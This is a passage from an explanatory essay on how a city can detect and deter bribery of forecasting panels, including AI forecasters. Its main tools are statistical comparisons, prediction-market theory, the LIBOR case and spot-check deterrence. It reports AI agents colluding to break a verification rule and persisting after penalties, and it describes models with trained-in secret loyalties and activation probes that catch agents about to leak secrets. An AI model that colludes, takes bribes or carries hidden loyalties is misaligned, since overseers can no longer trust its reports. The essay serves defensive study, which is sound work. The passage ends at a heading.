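| 5 points | 784 | 6 |
| 10 points | 196 | 2 |
| 20 points | 49 | 1 |

If the city asks one question a month, collecting 784 outcomes takes 65 years and making six comparisons takes half a year. Averaging many runs of the copy on each question would reduce the number of comparisons needed from six to three.

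These figures are somewhat optimistic. If the city tests five honest forecasters separately, it has a 23 percent chance of flagging at least one. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 percent per forecaster raises the number needed to detect a 5-point bias to 1,168 outcomes or nine comparisons. The city also has to know in advance how noisy the reports are. And forecasts that are biased relative to the outcomes don't prove a bribe, since an honest forecaster may overestimate floods.

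An operator who has taken the firm's money can also lie less often. If the operator adds 5 points to only one question in five, a city that pools all its questions needs about 150 comparisons to detect the bias. If the city knows which questions matter to the firm, it can examine those alone and again needs only six.

### When the firm has bought the copy too

The fast method works only if the copy is honest. If the copy also exaggerates by 5 points, the average difference between the two is zero, so no number of comparisons will reveal the bias. If the copy exaggerates by 4 points, the difference is 1 point and the city needs 142 comparisons.

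Whether the copy is also compromised depends on how the firm interfered. If the firm paid the operator to edit the forecaster's instructions, a copy supplied by that operator will probably contain the same edit. If the firm had a secret loyalty trained into the model, every copy of that model has it. False flood records distort the forecasts of any copy that uses them. The city is safest if it saves a copy before anyone has a reason to bribe the forecaster, and runs that copy itself on data it collected.

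An old copy may still differ from the current forecaster for innocent reasons, such as an update to the model. The city can allow for this by checking whether the gap between the two changed after the suspected bribe. With the same noise, it would need 12 comparisons from before that point and 12 from after.

Comparing a suspected forecaster with the other panel members is a poor substitute for comparing it with a copy of itself. A forecaster with better river data might honestly report 5 points more than the rest for years. If the city asked more questions, it would become more certain of the gap but still wouldn't know who was right.

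Comparing panel members with one another also fails when several of them share the bias. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) describes this problem in figure skating. Judges gave skaters from their own country noticeably higher marks than the other judges did, and 20 to 25 performances were enough to show it. But this difference made up only 25 to 30 percent of the advantage skaters got from having a judge from their own country on the panel. The rest came from higher marks by judges from other countries, possibly because judges were trading votes. Comparing judges' marks for the same performance misses this part and understates the total advantage, because the other judges' marks are too high as well.

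### Reports that lean one way

Zitzewitz found the shared bias by comparing the marks the same skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel. The city could similarly compare its panel's forecasts for projects the construction firm is bidding on with its forecasts for other projects.

Forecasts that favour the firm don't prove bribery, because a builder of flood barriers will naturally bid where floods are likely. The city can get better evidence by giving a forecaster the same documents twice, once with the firm's name and once with an invented one. If the forecast changes, the name is affecting it. This test could expose an instruction or a trained trigger that depends on the name, but not an operator who recognises the test and doesn't tamper with the result. None of these comparisons would help if the firm had bribed whoever chooses the questions, because every forecaster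 could then be reporting honestly.

### Who knows, and who gets paid

LIBOR, a set of interest rates used in financial contracts around the world, came from panels much like the city's. Between 6 and 18 banks sat on each panel and submitted estimates of their borrowing costs, according to the Wheatley Review (2012), a British review of the system. Traders at the Swiss bank UBS, who stood to gain from small changes in the yen rate, paid brokers to help influence other banks' submissions. UBS was itself on the panel, so it was not an outside party, but the payments served the same purpose as the construction firm's would.

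Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reports in *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* that UBS staff made at least 2,000 documented requests for improper submissions and discussed manipulation in open chat forums and group emails. At least 45 people, including senior managers, took part or knew. Yet UBS's compliance department and five internal audits missed it, according to Compliance Week. This is strong evidence against the idea that schemes involving many people soon come to light. People may keep quiet when they profit from a scheme or when their managers are part of it.

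UBS's traders also disguised the payments as ordinary business. The FCA's *Final Notice* describes "wash trades", pairs of trades that cancelled each other out and whose only commercial purpose was to generate fees for the broker. Treasury & Risk's *UBS Fined $1.5 Billion for Libor Manipulation* (2012) reports that nine such trades earned one broker more than £170,000. The construction firm could likewise hire a forecaster's owner as a consultant and overpay for the work. The contract might look odd to someone who already suspected the owner, but it would not arouse suspicion by itself.

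Fraud is often exposed by people who report it. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, nearly three times as many as any other method. But the typical fraud had lasted 12 months by the time it was found, and the true delay is probably longer because the survey includes only frauds that somebody found. Even 12 months is too long for a city that will sign a construction contract in three. Frauds with three or more perpetrators also had a larger median loss, at $324,000 compared with $55,000 for those with one.

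An AI panel may need fewer people to keep the secret. One engineer can change the instructions of every forecaster that a company runs.

On the other hand, an AI system can leave better records than a person. The UBS traders made some requests aloud, and nobody knows how many. An offer made to a model has to arrive as an input, which the city can require the operator to store. This helps against a firm that contacts the model without the operator's knowledge. If the operator took the bribe, the records are much less useful unless they go straight to the city as they are made, because otherwise the operator controls them.

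### Decoy offers

The city can also test operators by offering them bribes. An intermediary posing as a construction firm offers an operator money for a higher forecast, and the city sees whether the operator accepts, refuses or reports the approach.

The main benefit may be that operators start to distrust real offers. If a fraction d of all offers are decoys and an operator who accepts one loses contracts worth L, a real bribe has to be worth more than

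d × L / (1 − d)

to the operator. With one decoy in ten offers and $1 million of contracts at stake, this comes to about $111,000. Under the earlier fixed-payment contract, the firm had only $99,200 to spare after covering the forecaster's lost score.

Decoys work less well against a briber the operator already knows, since a long-standing business partner is unlikely to be working for the city. Their results are also hard to interpret when the target is a model. The model may refuse only because it suspects a scam, as it may have with the $5 card, or accept because it thinks the offer is a test.

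### Signals inside the model

A monitor could look for signs of a corrupt bargain in the model's internal activity before the model answers. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a related idea with two AI agents in a simulated workplace. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator had told it never to share. The other asked for it over as many as 20 rounds, offering no payment. Raghav trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads an AI model's activations, to recognise when the first agent was about to reveal the secret.

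With the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 outputs that revealed the secret (82 percent) before the model wrote them. It also flagged 5.5 percent of the outputs in conversations where the agent never gave in. Those outputs are far more numerous, so only 24 percent of all flags marked real leaks. Of the conversations without a leak, 59 percent had at least one false alarm. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a version of the probe that read the model's private reasoning caught 14 of 26 leaks and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of outputs.

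The probe mostly detects upcoming disclosures, whether or not the rules allow them. Just after the agent had read the secret, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure, including permitted ones. It gave little warning further ahead of a disclosure and could barely predict whether a conversation would ever end in a leak. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples did almost as well without access to the model's internals.

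### Whether to publish each report

Most of these tests need the individual reports, so publishing those reports under the forecasters' names would let journalists and rival firms look for bias too. It would also let the construction firm check whether a forecaster it had bribed gave the report it paid for.

At the 2002 Olympics, a French figure skating judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for a vote for a French couple. The sport's governing body then stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, arguing that judges could now break a corrupt agreement without being found out. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20 percent after the change. The increase was not statistically significant, and the governing body enlarged the panels at the same time, so the result does not show that secrecy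 made things worse. But there is no sign that it helped. Zitzewitz suggests that outsiders could no longer monitor the judges and that the governing body's own checks were too weak to replace them. He recommends publishing the marks as a ready-made dataset, which would make outside analysis easier without helping anyone enforce a corrupt deal.

Banks' individual LIBOR submissions were published daily, which helped a bank estimate how far its next submission would move the rate. As a compromise, the Wheatley Review recommended delaying publication by at least three months while the administrator and the regulator continued to see every submission immediately. The city could likewise give its auditors the five reports immediately and publish them after the decision.

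Delaying the release of the reports does not stop a patient firm, which can withhold payment until they appear. Keeping them secret permanently leaves the firm less sure that it got what it paid for, because an operator could take the money, report honestly and show the firm a forged record.

The larger the lie, the less doubt the firm has that the bribe worked. If the city publishes only the average, and the firm can predict each of the other four reports to within about 3 points, it can work out the bribed report to within about 6 points. That is enough to confirm a report of 95 percent, but not to tell 40 percent from an honest 35. A firm that insists on proof would have to pay for a larger lie, which the city's auditors could easily see.

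## Excluding or discounting suspected participants

If the city suspects that the construction firm has bought one of its five forecasters, it can ignore that forecaster (exclusion) or keep the report and believe it less (suspicion). To exclude a forecaster, the city only has to decide who belongs on the panel, but to discount a report properly, it must estimate how likely the bribe is and have some idea of what the briber wants.

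### Rules in advance and removal afterwards

A conflict-of-interest rule excludes participants before anyone has reported. The city might bar any forecaster whose owner has worked for a likely bidder in the past three years. Applying the rule doesn't require accusing anyone or catching a lie, but it only covers interests the city can find out about, and a briber will try to hide the payment. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, suggest restricting who may trade and asking traders for conflict-of-interest statements, though they tested neither. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, proposes limiting a prediction market to a small group of trusted players when manipulation is a worry. It predicts that this would work better than asking one of them for a forecast or averaging all their forecasts.

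The city can also remove a forecaster after finding evidence against it, but it will sometimes remove an honest one. Suppose one forecaster in ten takes bribes, and the city's test flags 80 percent of the bribed forecasters and 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 forecasters, the test flags 80 bribed and 45 honest ones, so 36 percent of those the city removes are honest.

Other AI systems on a panel may not be able to tell manipulation from honest mistakes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) puts agents that do either in a single category of unreliable members, because the reliable agents cannot distinguish them. A city that only wants a better forecast may not need to know why a forecaster is wrong, but it does need to know if exclusion would also cost the forecaster contracts and its reputation.

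### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

A group can sometimes reach agreement without identifying its faulty members. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. They prove that the loyal generals can always do this if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A panel of four to six members can therefore tolerate one traitor, and tolerating two takes at least seven members.

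Three generals are too few to cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says he was told to retreat. Either the commander gave different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

The limit rests on several assumptions:

- The members have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, with no trusted centre. If all five forecasters send their reports straight to the city, the city sees one list of numbers and the problem disappears. The median of that list can withstand two liars.
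- Nobody can prove what anyone else said. University lecture notes, also titled *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explain that if members sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the problem can be solved as long as at least two generals are loyal.
- Every member can reach every other member. If some links are missing, the answer also depends on the pattern of links.
- Honest members behave predictably, and the number of faulty ones is fixed and known. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that language models break both conditions, because their answers vary from run to run and an attack can spread from one agent to another.

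Groups of language models sometimes seem to exceed the limit. In pilot tests for *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school arithmetic problems kept their consensus with as many as six malicious members, or 85.7 percent of the group. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it limits what a procedure can guarantee against the worst possible attack, while the tests measured accuracy under particular attacks, on problems that an honest model can solve alone. The theorem also covers only agreement, so a panel within the limit can still agree on a bad forecast.

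### What exclusion costs

Removing a forecaster throws away what it knows. Suppose each of the five forecasters has a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent. The average of five then has a typical error of 4.5 points, and the average of four has one of 5 points. If one forecaster adds b points to its honest estimate, the expected squared error of the average is

100/5 + (b/5)²

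if the city keeps the forecaster, and 100/4 = 25 if the city removes it. Keeping it is better as long as b is below about 11 points, even if the city is certain of the bribe. If the chance of a bribe is only 20 percent, keeping it is better unless the exaggeration would be more than 25 points.

These thresholds fall when forecasters share information. With an error correlation of 0.5, the thresholds are about 8 and 18 points. If two forecasters are identical copies, removing one does not reduce accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the bribed report still contains the honest estimate, whereas a forecaster that reports 95 percent whatever the evidence adds no information.

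Conflict-of-interest rules can be especially harmful because the people who know most about a subject often have business in it. The forecaster with the best river data may belong to an engineering company that works for half the bidders. If the city bars every such company, it may be left with three general-purpose models from one developer. Those models are likely to make the same mistakes, and the firm could corrupt all three through a single employee of the developer.

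Exclusion also gives the firm a new way to attack, by getting honest forecasters removed. On the panel with honest forecasts of 30, 32, 35, 36 and 40 percent, both the mean and the median fell just short of the 36 percent needed for a barrier. If the firm can get the two lowest forecasters excluded, the mean of the rest is 37 and the median is 36, so the city builds the barrier even though every forecast was honest.

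False accusations are even more effective when combined with real bribes. If the firm pays the two lowest forecasters to report 95 percent, the median rises only to 40. If it then uses a false accusation to get the forecaster who reported 35 excluded, the remaining reports are 36, 40, 95 and 95, and the median rises to 67.5.

Framing a forecaster may be easier than bribing it, because nobody has to agree to anything. The firm could send money to an account that the AI system controls, or write an email thanking the owner for its help and make sure a journalist sees it. A rule that excludes anyone who receives an offer would be particularly easy to exploit. It would also discourage owners from reporting offers, since an honest report would get them excluded.

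The city can make framing less useful by requiring evidence that the forecaster's side accepted the payment or that the forecast changed. It can also replace an excluded forecaster with one drawn at random from a reserve list. The firm could then remove a low forecast, but it couldn't be sure that a higher one would replace it.

### Discounting a report

The city can give a doubtful report partial weight. Suppose the firm sells pumps, and the city asks an AI inspection system whether a pump is good or bad. Before the inspection, the city thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the pump is good. An honest report is right 90 percent of the time. The city also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the firm has bribed the inspector, which would then say "good" whatever it found.

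If the pump is good, the inspector says "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. If the pump is bad, it says "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. After a "good" report, the chance that the pump really is good is therefore

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28) = 77 percent

instead of 90 percent. A "bad" report keeps its full weight. Only an honest inspector would say "bad", so the chance that the pump is bad is still 90 percent.

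| Chance that the firm bought the inspector | Chance the pump is good after "good" | Chance the pump is bad after "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 90% |
| 20% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 63% | 90% |

The city can also use each report to judge how likely the firm is to have bribed the inspector. A "good" report raises that probability from 20 to 33 percent, and a "bad" report lowers it to zero.

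The same reasoning explains why people tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest. This reasoning depends on knowing which conclusion a briber would want. If there is a 10 percent chance that the firm bribed the inspector and a 10 percent chance that a rival did, to have the pump rejected, then a bribe could explain either report, and each justifies 82 percent confidence in its conclusion.

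Agreement among several inspectors is much weaker evidence if one bribe could cover all of them. Suppose five inspectors, whose honest errors are independent, all say "good". If the firm had a separate 20 percent chance of bribing each one, the city can be 99.7 percent sure that the pump is good. If instead there is a 20 percent chance that the firm bribed all five at once, for example through a company that runs them all, the city can be only 77 percent sure, about the same as with a single report.

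In that second case, the city should be more confident that the pump is good if one of the five inspectors says "bad" than if all five say "good". A "bad" report means the firm did not bribe the whole panel, and four honest "good" reports against one "bad" put the chance of a good pump at 99.9 percent. But a firm that understood this would have one of its five inspectors say "bad". Reports against the briber's interest are therefore credible only as long as the briber isn't using them to hide the bribery.

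### Traders who profit from correcting a lie

Discounting keeps the city from trusting a suspect report too much, but the city still learns less than it would from an honest one. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that a market can do better and may even benefit from a manipulator.

In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders know the target's average but not its exact value. They correct for that average. If they expect the construction firm to push a flood contract up by 5 points, they treat the price as 5 points too high and sell, so the average target has no effect on prices. Trades that come from the unpredictable part of the manipulation lose money on average to anyone with better information. This attracts additional informed traders and gives them a reason to learn more, which can make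 prices more accurate on average.

The claim is about average accuracy. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, a plain-language account of the theory, accepts that an individual purchase can push a price the wrong way. Accuracy improves because traders know in advance that somebody may try to manipulate the price. The post adds that the theory makes assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

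One commenter asked how an insider with real information could prove it was not a manipulator. The objection is fair, because traders who discount every suspicious purchase will also discount some honest ones.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They gave half the traders in some markets a bonus that rose with the median price, so those traders wanted a high price whatever their information. According to Chen, Gao and colleagues in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, the manipulators tried to raise prices, but the other traders counteracted them by accepting trades at lower prices, and accuracy did not suffer. In a follow-up experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast from the prices. These traders also tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were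 no less accurate. Both experiments support the claim that manipulators may do no harm, but are weaker evidence that manipulators help.

### When the correction fails

The manipulators in those experiments paid for their own losses, and each would have preferred to let the others do the expensive trading. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed both restraints. At most one manipulator was active at a time, and this person knew the true outcome and held a third of the money in the market. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was rewarded only for how much a group of forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome.

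In two sets of markets without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the traders' information was 0.69 and 0.59. With manipulators it was 0.02, so prices were useless, though traders' unfilled offers to buy and sell still carried some information. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind and deliberately favoured the manipulator, so the result shows that manipulation can destroy a market's value but not how often it would.

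The difference between the experiments matters for the city because a construction firm that takes its losses into account resembles Hanson and Oprea's manipulator, while a foreign government with a large budget is more like the one in Deck and colleagues' experiment. The reassuring history of real markets may not apply to a manipulator with a large budget. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from sites that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars.

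A market can also fail to correct a manipulation fully, especially if few traders have independent information. Rasooly and Rozzi, who ran the experiment on 817 small markets, predict from their model that later trades undo only part of a manipulation.

Another failure occurs when traders can influence the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders who bet on the result of a vote and then cast the votes. If the second trader is likely enough to take part, the first sets the price at one of two fixed levels, such as 25 or 75 percent, and leaves room for the second to share the profit. The price then reveals very little of what the first trader knows. An AI system that manages a project and forecasts when it will finish would be in a similar position.

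For the flood panel, the city would first have to create a reward for correcting the combined forecast, for example by letting forecasters bet against it before the city acts.

### A stake that everyone knows about

Chen, Gao and colleagues study a trader whose interest is publicly known. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a prediction market to decide how many flu vaccines to buy, and a vaccine maker trades in it. The company gains from a high forecast, so others have little reason to believe it when it raises the price.

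The company can sometimes convince others that its evidence is strong by making a move that would lose it more than it gained if the evidence were weak. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a trader called Alice would honestly estimate the probability at 64 percent after a strong signal and 54 percent after a weak one. With a weak signal, moving the price to 64 percent would lower her expected market score by 0.021, but convincing the next trader, Bob, that her signal was strong would earn her 0.1 from outside the market. Bob therefore can't trust a move to 64 percent.

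The more Alice exaggerates, the more she loses. By the same formula, moving the price to about 75 percent would lose her 0.1 if her signal were weak, which cancels the gain. If her signal is strong, she loses only about 0.03, because 75 percent is closer to what she believes. Alice can therefore move the price to 75 percent when her signal is strong and report 54 percent honestly when it is weak. Bob reads 75 percent as a strong signal, adds his own information and moves the price to the right level. As with the pump inspector, only the report that favours Alice's interest needs extra proof.

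This depends on Bob knowing about Alice's stake. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if she has a stake only with some probability, and the stake is large enough, the arrangement no longer works. An Alice with a stake and a weak signal can report 64 percent, exactly as an honest Alice with a strong signal would, and Bob can't tell them apart. A secret bribe creates this situation. Even when the stake is public, other stable outcomes exist in which Alice makes the same report whatever her signal, and we can't be certain from the theory which outcome traders will reach.

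The two theories therefore suit different threats. An insurer with a known stake in a flood barrier could back up its advice by accepting a much larger penalty for a wrong forecast whenever it recommends building. If the threat is a secret bribe, the city has to rely on other people being able to profit from correcting the report.

### Weights based on past performance

A city that uses the same forecasters for years doesn't have to guess how much to trust each one. It can give more weight to those with good records. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested this with five AI evaluators that scored other models' answers from 0 to 10. They simulated 5,000 rounds with three evaluators in each. After every round, the system updated an evaluator's weight w by the rule

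w ← w × (1 + λ(0.5 − d))

where d is the distance between the evaluator's score and the combined score, as a share of the full scale, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight also had a lower and an upper limit.

The table shows how much the attack changed the average payment to the models being scored when 80 percent of the evaluators were malicious, so a figure closer to zero is better.

| Attack | Plain average | Trust weights | Median |
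|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in scores | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Large lies on some occasions only | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% |

The weights made almost no difference. With so many malicious evaluators, no way of combining scores could be expected to stop a coordinated attack. However, the weights also did not help against the first two attacks, while using the median did.

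The first reason Tian and colleagues give is that an evaluator gained trust whenever its score was within half the scale of the combined score. Typical distances were 9 to 21 percent of the scale, so most weights could rise to the limit. Under this rule, a flood forecaster that exaggerated by 5 points every month would gain trust each time. The second reason is that the system judged each evaluator against a consensus the evaluator had helped to set, so an honest evaluator looks unreliable if liars dominate the consensus.

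Better settings would fix the first problem. The second requires evidence from outside the panel, and the paper suggests occasional tasks with stronger supervision.

Even when records are accurate, a participant can earn trust and then take a bribe. Suppose a forecaster reports honestly for two years and its weight grows to 3 while the other four stay at 1. Its forecast now makes up 43 percent of the weighted average instead of 20 percent. A 50-point lie therefore moves the result by 21 points instead of 10. At $1 million per point, the firm gets an extra $11 million of spending from the same lie.

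A good record is also valuable to the owner, which makes the owner more reluctant to take a bribe. If the record brings in an extra $200,000 a year and the owner expects to use it for three more years, a bribe that would certainly destroy it would have to be at least $600,000. But if the owner plans to replace the model next month, the record may be worth almost nothing. AI developers replace their models often, so the city would do better to attach the record to the owner than to the model. Even then, the firm could buy a company with a good record, or bribe an employee who doesn't share in the company's future earnings.

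Records are also weak evidence about unusual cases. A forecaster that made forty honest forecasts of minor floods when nobody was paying it to lie may still lie when a $100 million contract depends on the answer. A cap on any participant's weight limits the damage a trusted participant can do if it is bribed, but also gives less influence to a forecaster that really is better.

### When distrust is the goal

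Some outside parties can get what they want by making the principal stop listening to the panel, even if the panel's answer is true. Suppose a rival supplier already sells pumps to the city and will keep its contract unless the city is at least 80 percent sure that the new pump is good. A "good" report from an inspector known to be honest would make the city 90 percent sure. But if the city believes there is more than about a 14 percent chance that somebody bribed the inspector, a "good" report leaves it less than 80 percent sure, and the rival keeps its contract. The rival can create that suspicion with a rumour, even if nobody ever offered the inspector a bribe.

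Choo and colleagues measured how much harm suspicion alone can do. In each of their 14 sessions, eight people traded contracts on which of three possible states was true, and four "managers" watched the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned them 100. In some rounds, two of the traders stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of manipulators being present.

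The most revealing rounds are those in which there were no manipulators.

| Rounds without manipulators | Managers knew this | Managers did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price identified the true state | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Managers' votes that followed the highest price | 89.3% | 75.6% |
| Right policy chosen | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| Average earnings implied by managers' votes | 312 | 237 |

Prices were just as informative when managers were unsure, and managers would have earned 374 units by always following them. Their votes were worth 237 units, so suspicion lost them 37 percent of what they could have earned. The share of correct policies also fell, but the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065).

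Some caution was reasonable because the managers couldn't know that these rounds had no manipulators, but they were more cautious than that justified. Across all the rounds in which they were unsure, including those with manipulators, always following the highest price would have earned 242 units on average, compared with 100 from the status quo. When manipulators were present, many managers voted against prices that were right, which made the managers' votes worth less than if they had ignored the market.

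The managers were students, and nobody has run the same experiment with an AI aggregator. People's trust may also be a poor guide to which method works better. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which markets outperformed group discussion when some members had a reason to manipulate, but both participants and observers trusted the groups more.

When a panel's members must agree among themselves, an outside party can also block a decision by preventing agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of language models that included malicious members and had to agree on one number. Groups that failed usually reached no decision at all rather than settling on a wrong number. A firm that profits from delay would gain as much from such a deadlock as from a favourable forecast.

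Some of the usual defences against bribery can help an attacker who wants to create distrust. Unlike an ordinary briber, who wants secrecy, this attacker gains when the city discovers the offer, and gains more if newspapers report it. The attacker can email a clumsy offer to each of the five forecasters and wait for one of them to come forward. If the city responds by discarding the whole panel, the attack has succeeded.

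The city can discount accusations the same way it discounts reports. A claim that somebody bribed the inspector deserves less weight when it comes from the rival supplier, and more when it comes from the company whose pump the inspector approved. The city can also decide beforehand what it will do if it loses confidence in a panel. If it appoints new inspectors and asks again, a rumour only delays the decision, whereas a rule of keeping the old contract would let the rival keep that contract by spreading a rumour.

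## Checking reports against the truth

When the city excludes or discounts a forecaster, it is acting on a guess about who took a bribe. It can reduce that guesswork by checking reports against the truth or against independent evidence. Checks cost money, so the city has to decide which reports to check, how often, and what a participant loses if it fails a check.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

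A participant that compares gains with losses refuses a bribe if

chance of getting caught × loss when caught > bribe

Suppose a forecaster earns $100 per report and would lose the fees for its next 50 reports, or $5,000, if the city caught it taking a bribe. A 2 percent chance of getting caught would then deter bribes below $100, and a 10 percent chance would deter bribes below $500. Even certain detection would not deter a bribe above $5,000.

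If each check costs $2,000, checking one report in ten adds an average of $200 to the price of a $100 report. If the penalty for failing a check were ten times as large, checking one report in a hundred would deter the same bribes and add only $20. However, the penalty can't exceed what the reporter has to lose, and a larger penalty does more harm when the check is wrong.

Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because an honest participant then risks the penalty too. If the city checks a share c of reports, and a check flags a bribed report with probability d and an honest one with probability a, the condition becomes

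c × (d − a) × loss > bribe

The city checks 10 percent of reports, and a forecaster that fails a check loses $5,000. The checks catch 80 percent of the bribed reports they cover and wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest ones. A forecaster therefore expects to lose $400 on a bribed report and $25, a quarter of its fee, on an honest one. The $375 difference means the checks deter bribes below that amount.

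The city can deter larger bribes with the same number of checks by concentrating them on the reports a firm has most reason to influence. Suppose the city buys 100 reports a year and can pay for ten checks. If the checks never err, spreading them at random deters bribes below $500. If only 20 of the reports concern projects the firm is bidding on, using all ten checks on those 20 deters bribes below $2,500. But forecasters could then take bribes on the other 80 without being caught, so the city should keep a few checks for those reports and choose which reports to check only after they all arrive.

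A participant's pay can also depend on a trusted check. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider students who grade one another's essays and a teaching assistant who re-grades a few. If the assistant re-grades an essay, the student earns a reward for agreeing with the assistant's grade. Otherwise, the student earns a fixed amount. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted grades than a large set of schemes that use peer prediction for the remaining essays. Students paid for agreeing with one another can coordinate on something easy to see, such as length, without reading the essay.

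*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the result follows partly from assuming that graders share a signal they can get without effort, which makes peer prediction useless from the start. It accepts that the criticism may still be strong, because signals that take little effort to get are common in practice. The theory is about lazy graders rather than bribed ones, but part of it also applies to bribery. Under random checks, a participant's best report doesn't depend on what the others report, so the firm can't change the fifth forecaster's best report by bribing the other four.

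### Who bears the loss

When the participant is an AI model, its owner loses the fees. That penalty is enough to deter a bribe if the owner is the one who would take it. If an engineer takes $3,000 to edit the forecaster's instructions, the company loses the $5,000 in fees, while the engineer loses only a job or whatever the company can recover from them. The penalty still gives the company a reason to supervise its staff. An owner that could close and reopen under another name has little to lose unless it leaves a deposit.

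An offer made directly to the model is harder to deter, because the prospect of a loss to the owner deters the model only if it acts to avoid that loss. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested penalties on models themselves. Its agents cooperated with each other to break a rule, and no outside party bribed them, so the results apply to bribery only by analogy.

Two agents each checked a piece of code for bugs, then decided whether to accept the other's work. A rule let them accept only after reading the other agent's complete test log, but the logs were too long to send, so they could obey the rule only by rejecting. Each agent earned 10 points if its verdict matched whether the other's work was correct, so accepting usually scored higher. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under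 different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
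| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An audit message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a small one on the others. The penalty was weak when judged by the deterrence condition. It only cancelled the 10 points an agent usually earned by accepting, so accepting correct work earned the same number of points as rejecting it. A larger penalty might have had a larger effect.

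Replacing one agent did not stop its partner from accepting unverified work. With the reward off, the partner still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. With the reward on, the two agents often colluded again within five episodes. The most reliable remedy short of wiping memory was to let the agents send complete logs, after which they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

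Cahyono used one kind of task, selected only pairs of agents that had already colluded, and let them keep their whole history. If bribery works similarly, a forecaster that remembers its earlier distorted reports might keep distorting them after the payments stop. A city that caught such a forecaster would then want to have its memory cleared as well as fine its owner.

### Waiting for the outcome

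The simplest check is to wait and see whether the flood comes. It needs no investigator, and the firm can't easily fake a flood. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was honest. If the honest forecast was 35 percent and the bribed one 40, a flood favours the bribed forecast by odds of only 8 to 7. Finding a 5-point bias this way can take hundreds of outcomes, so the check misses small or occasional lies.

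It also misses bribes to an owner who expects to have left the business in five years. The city could hold a deposit until then, but honest forecasters will charge for it. If money costs them 5 percent a year, a $1 million deposit costs $50,000 a year.

### Paying for an investigation

The city can instead publish each report, allow a week for challenges and investigate only if someone objects. Polymarket settles its bets roughly this way, and a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2 percent of its contracts lead to a vote by holders of UMA tokens. The system is cheap because most answers go unchallenged. But by May 2026 traders had already disputed more than 1,150 bets that year, more than in all of 2025.

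This check depends on somebody having a reason to object. Suppose a challenger must spend $200 on research, then wins $750 if the investigation supports the challenge and loses $750 if it doesn't. A challenger who is 60 percent sure expects to lose $50 and stays silent, while one who is 70 percent sure expects to gain $100. Investigations therefore miss bribes that raise only mild suspicion and bribes that cost thousands of taxpayers a little each. They also miss a bribe to the investigator. A rival who profits from delay can also challenge honest reports to hold up the decision.

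### Language models as dispute judges

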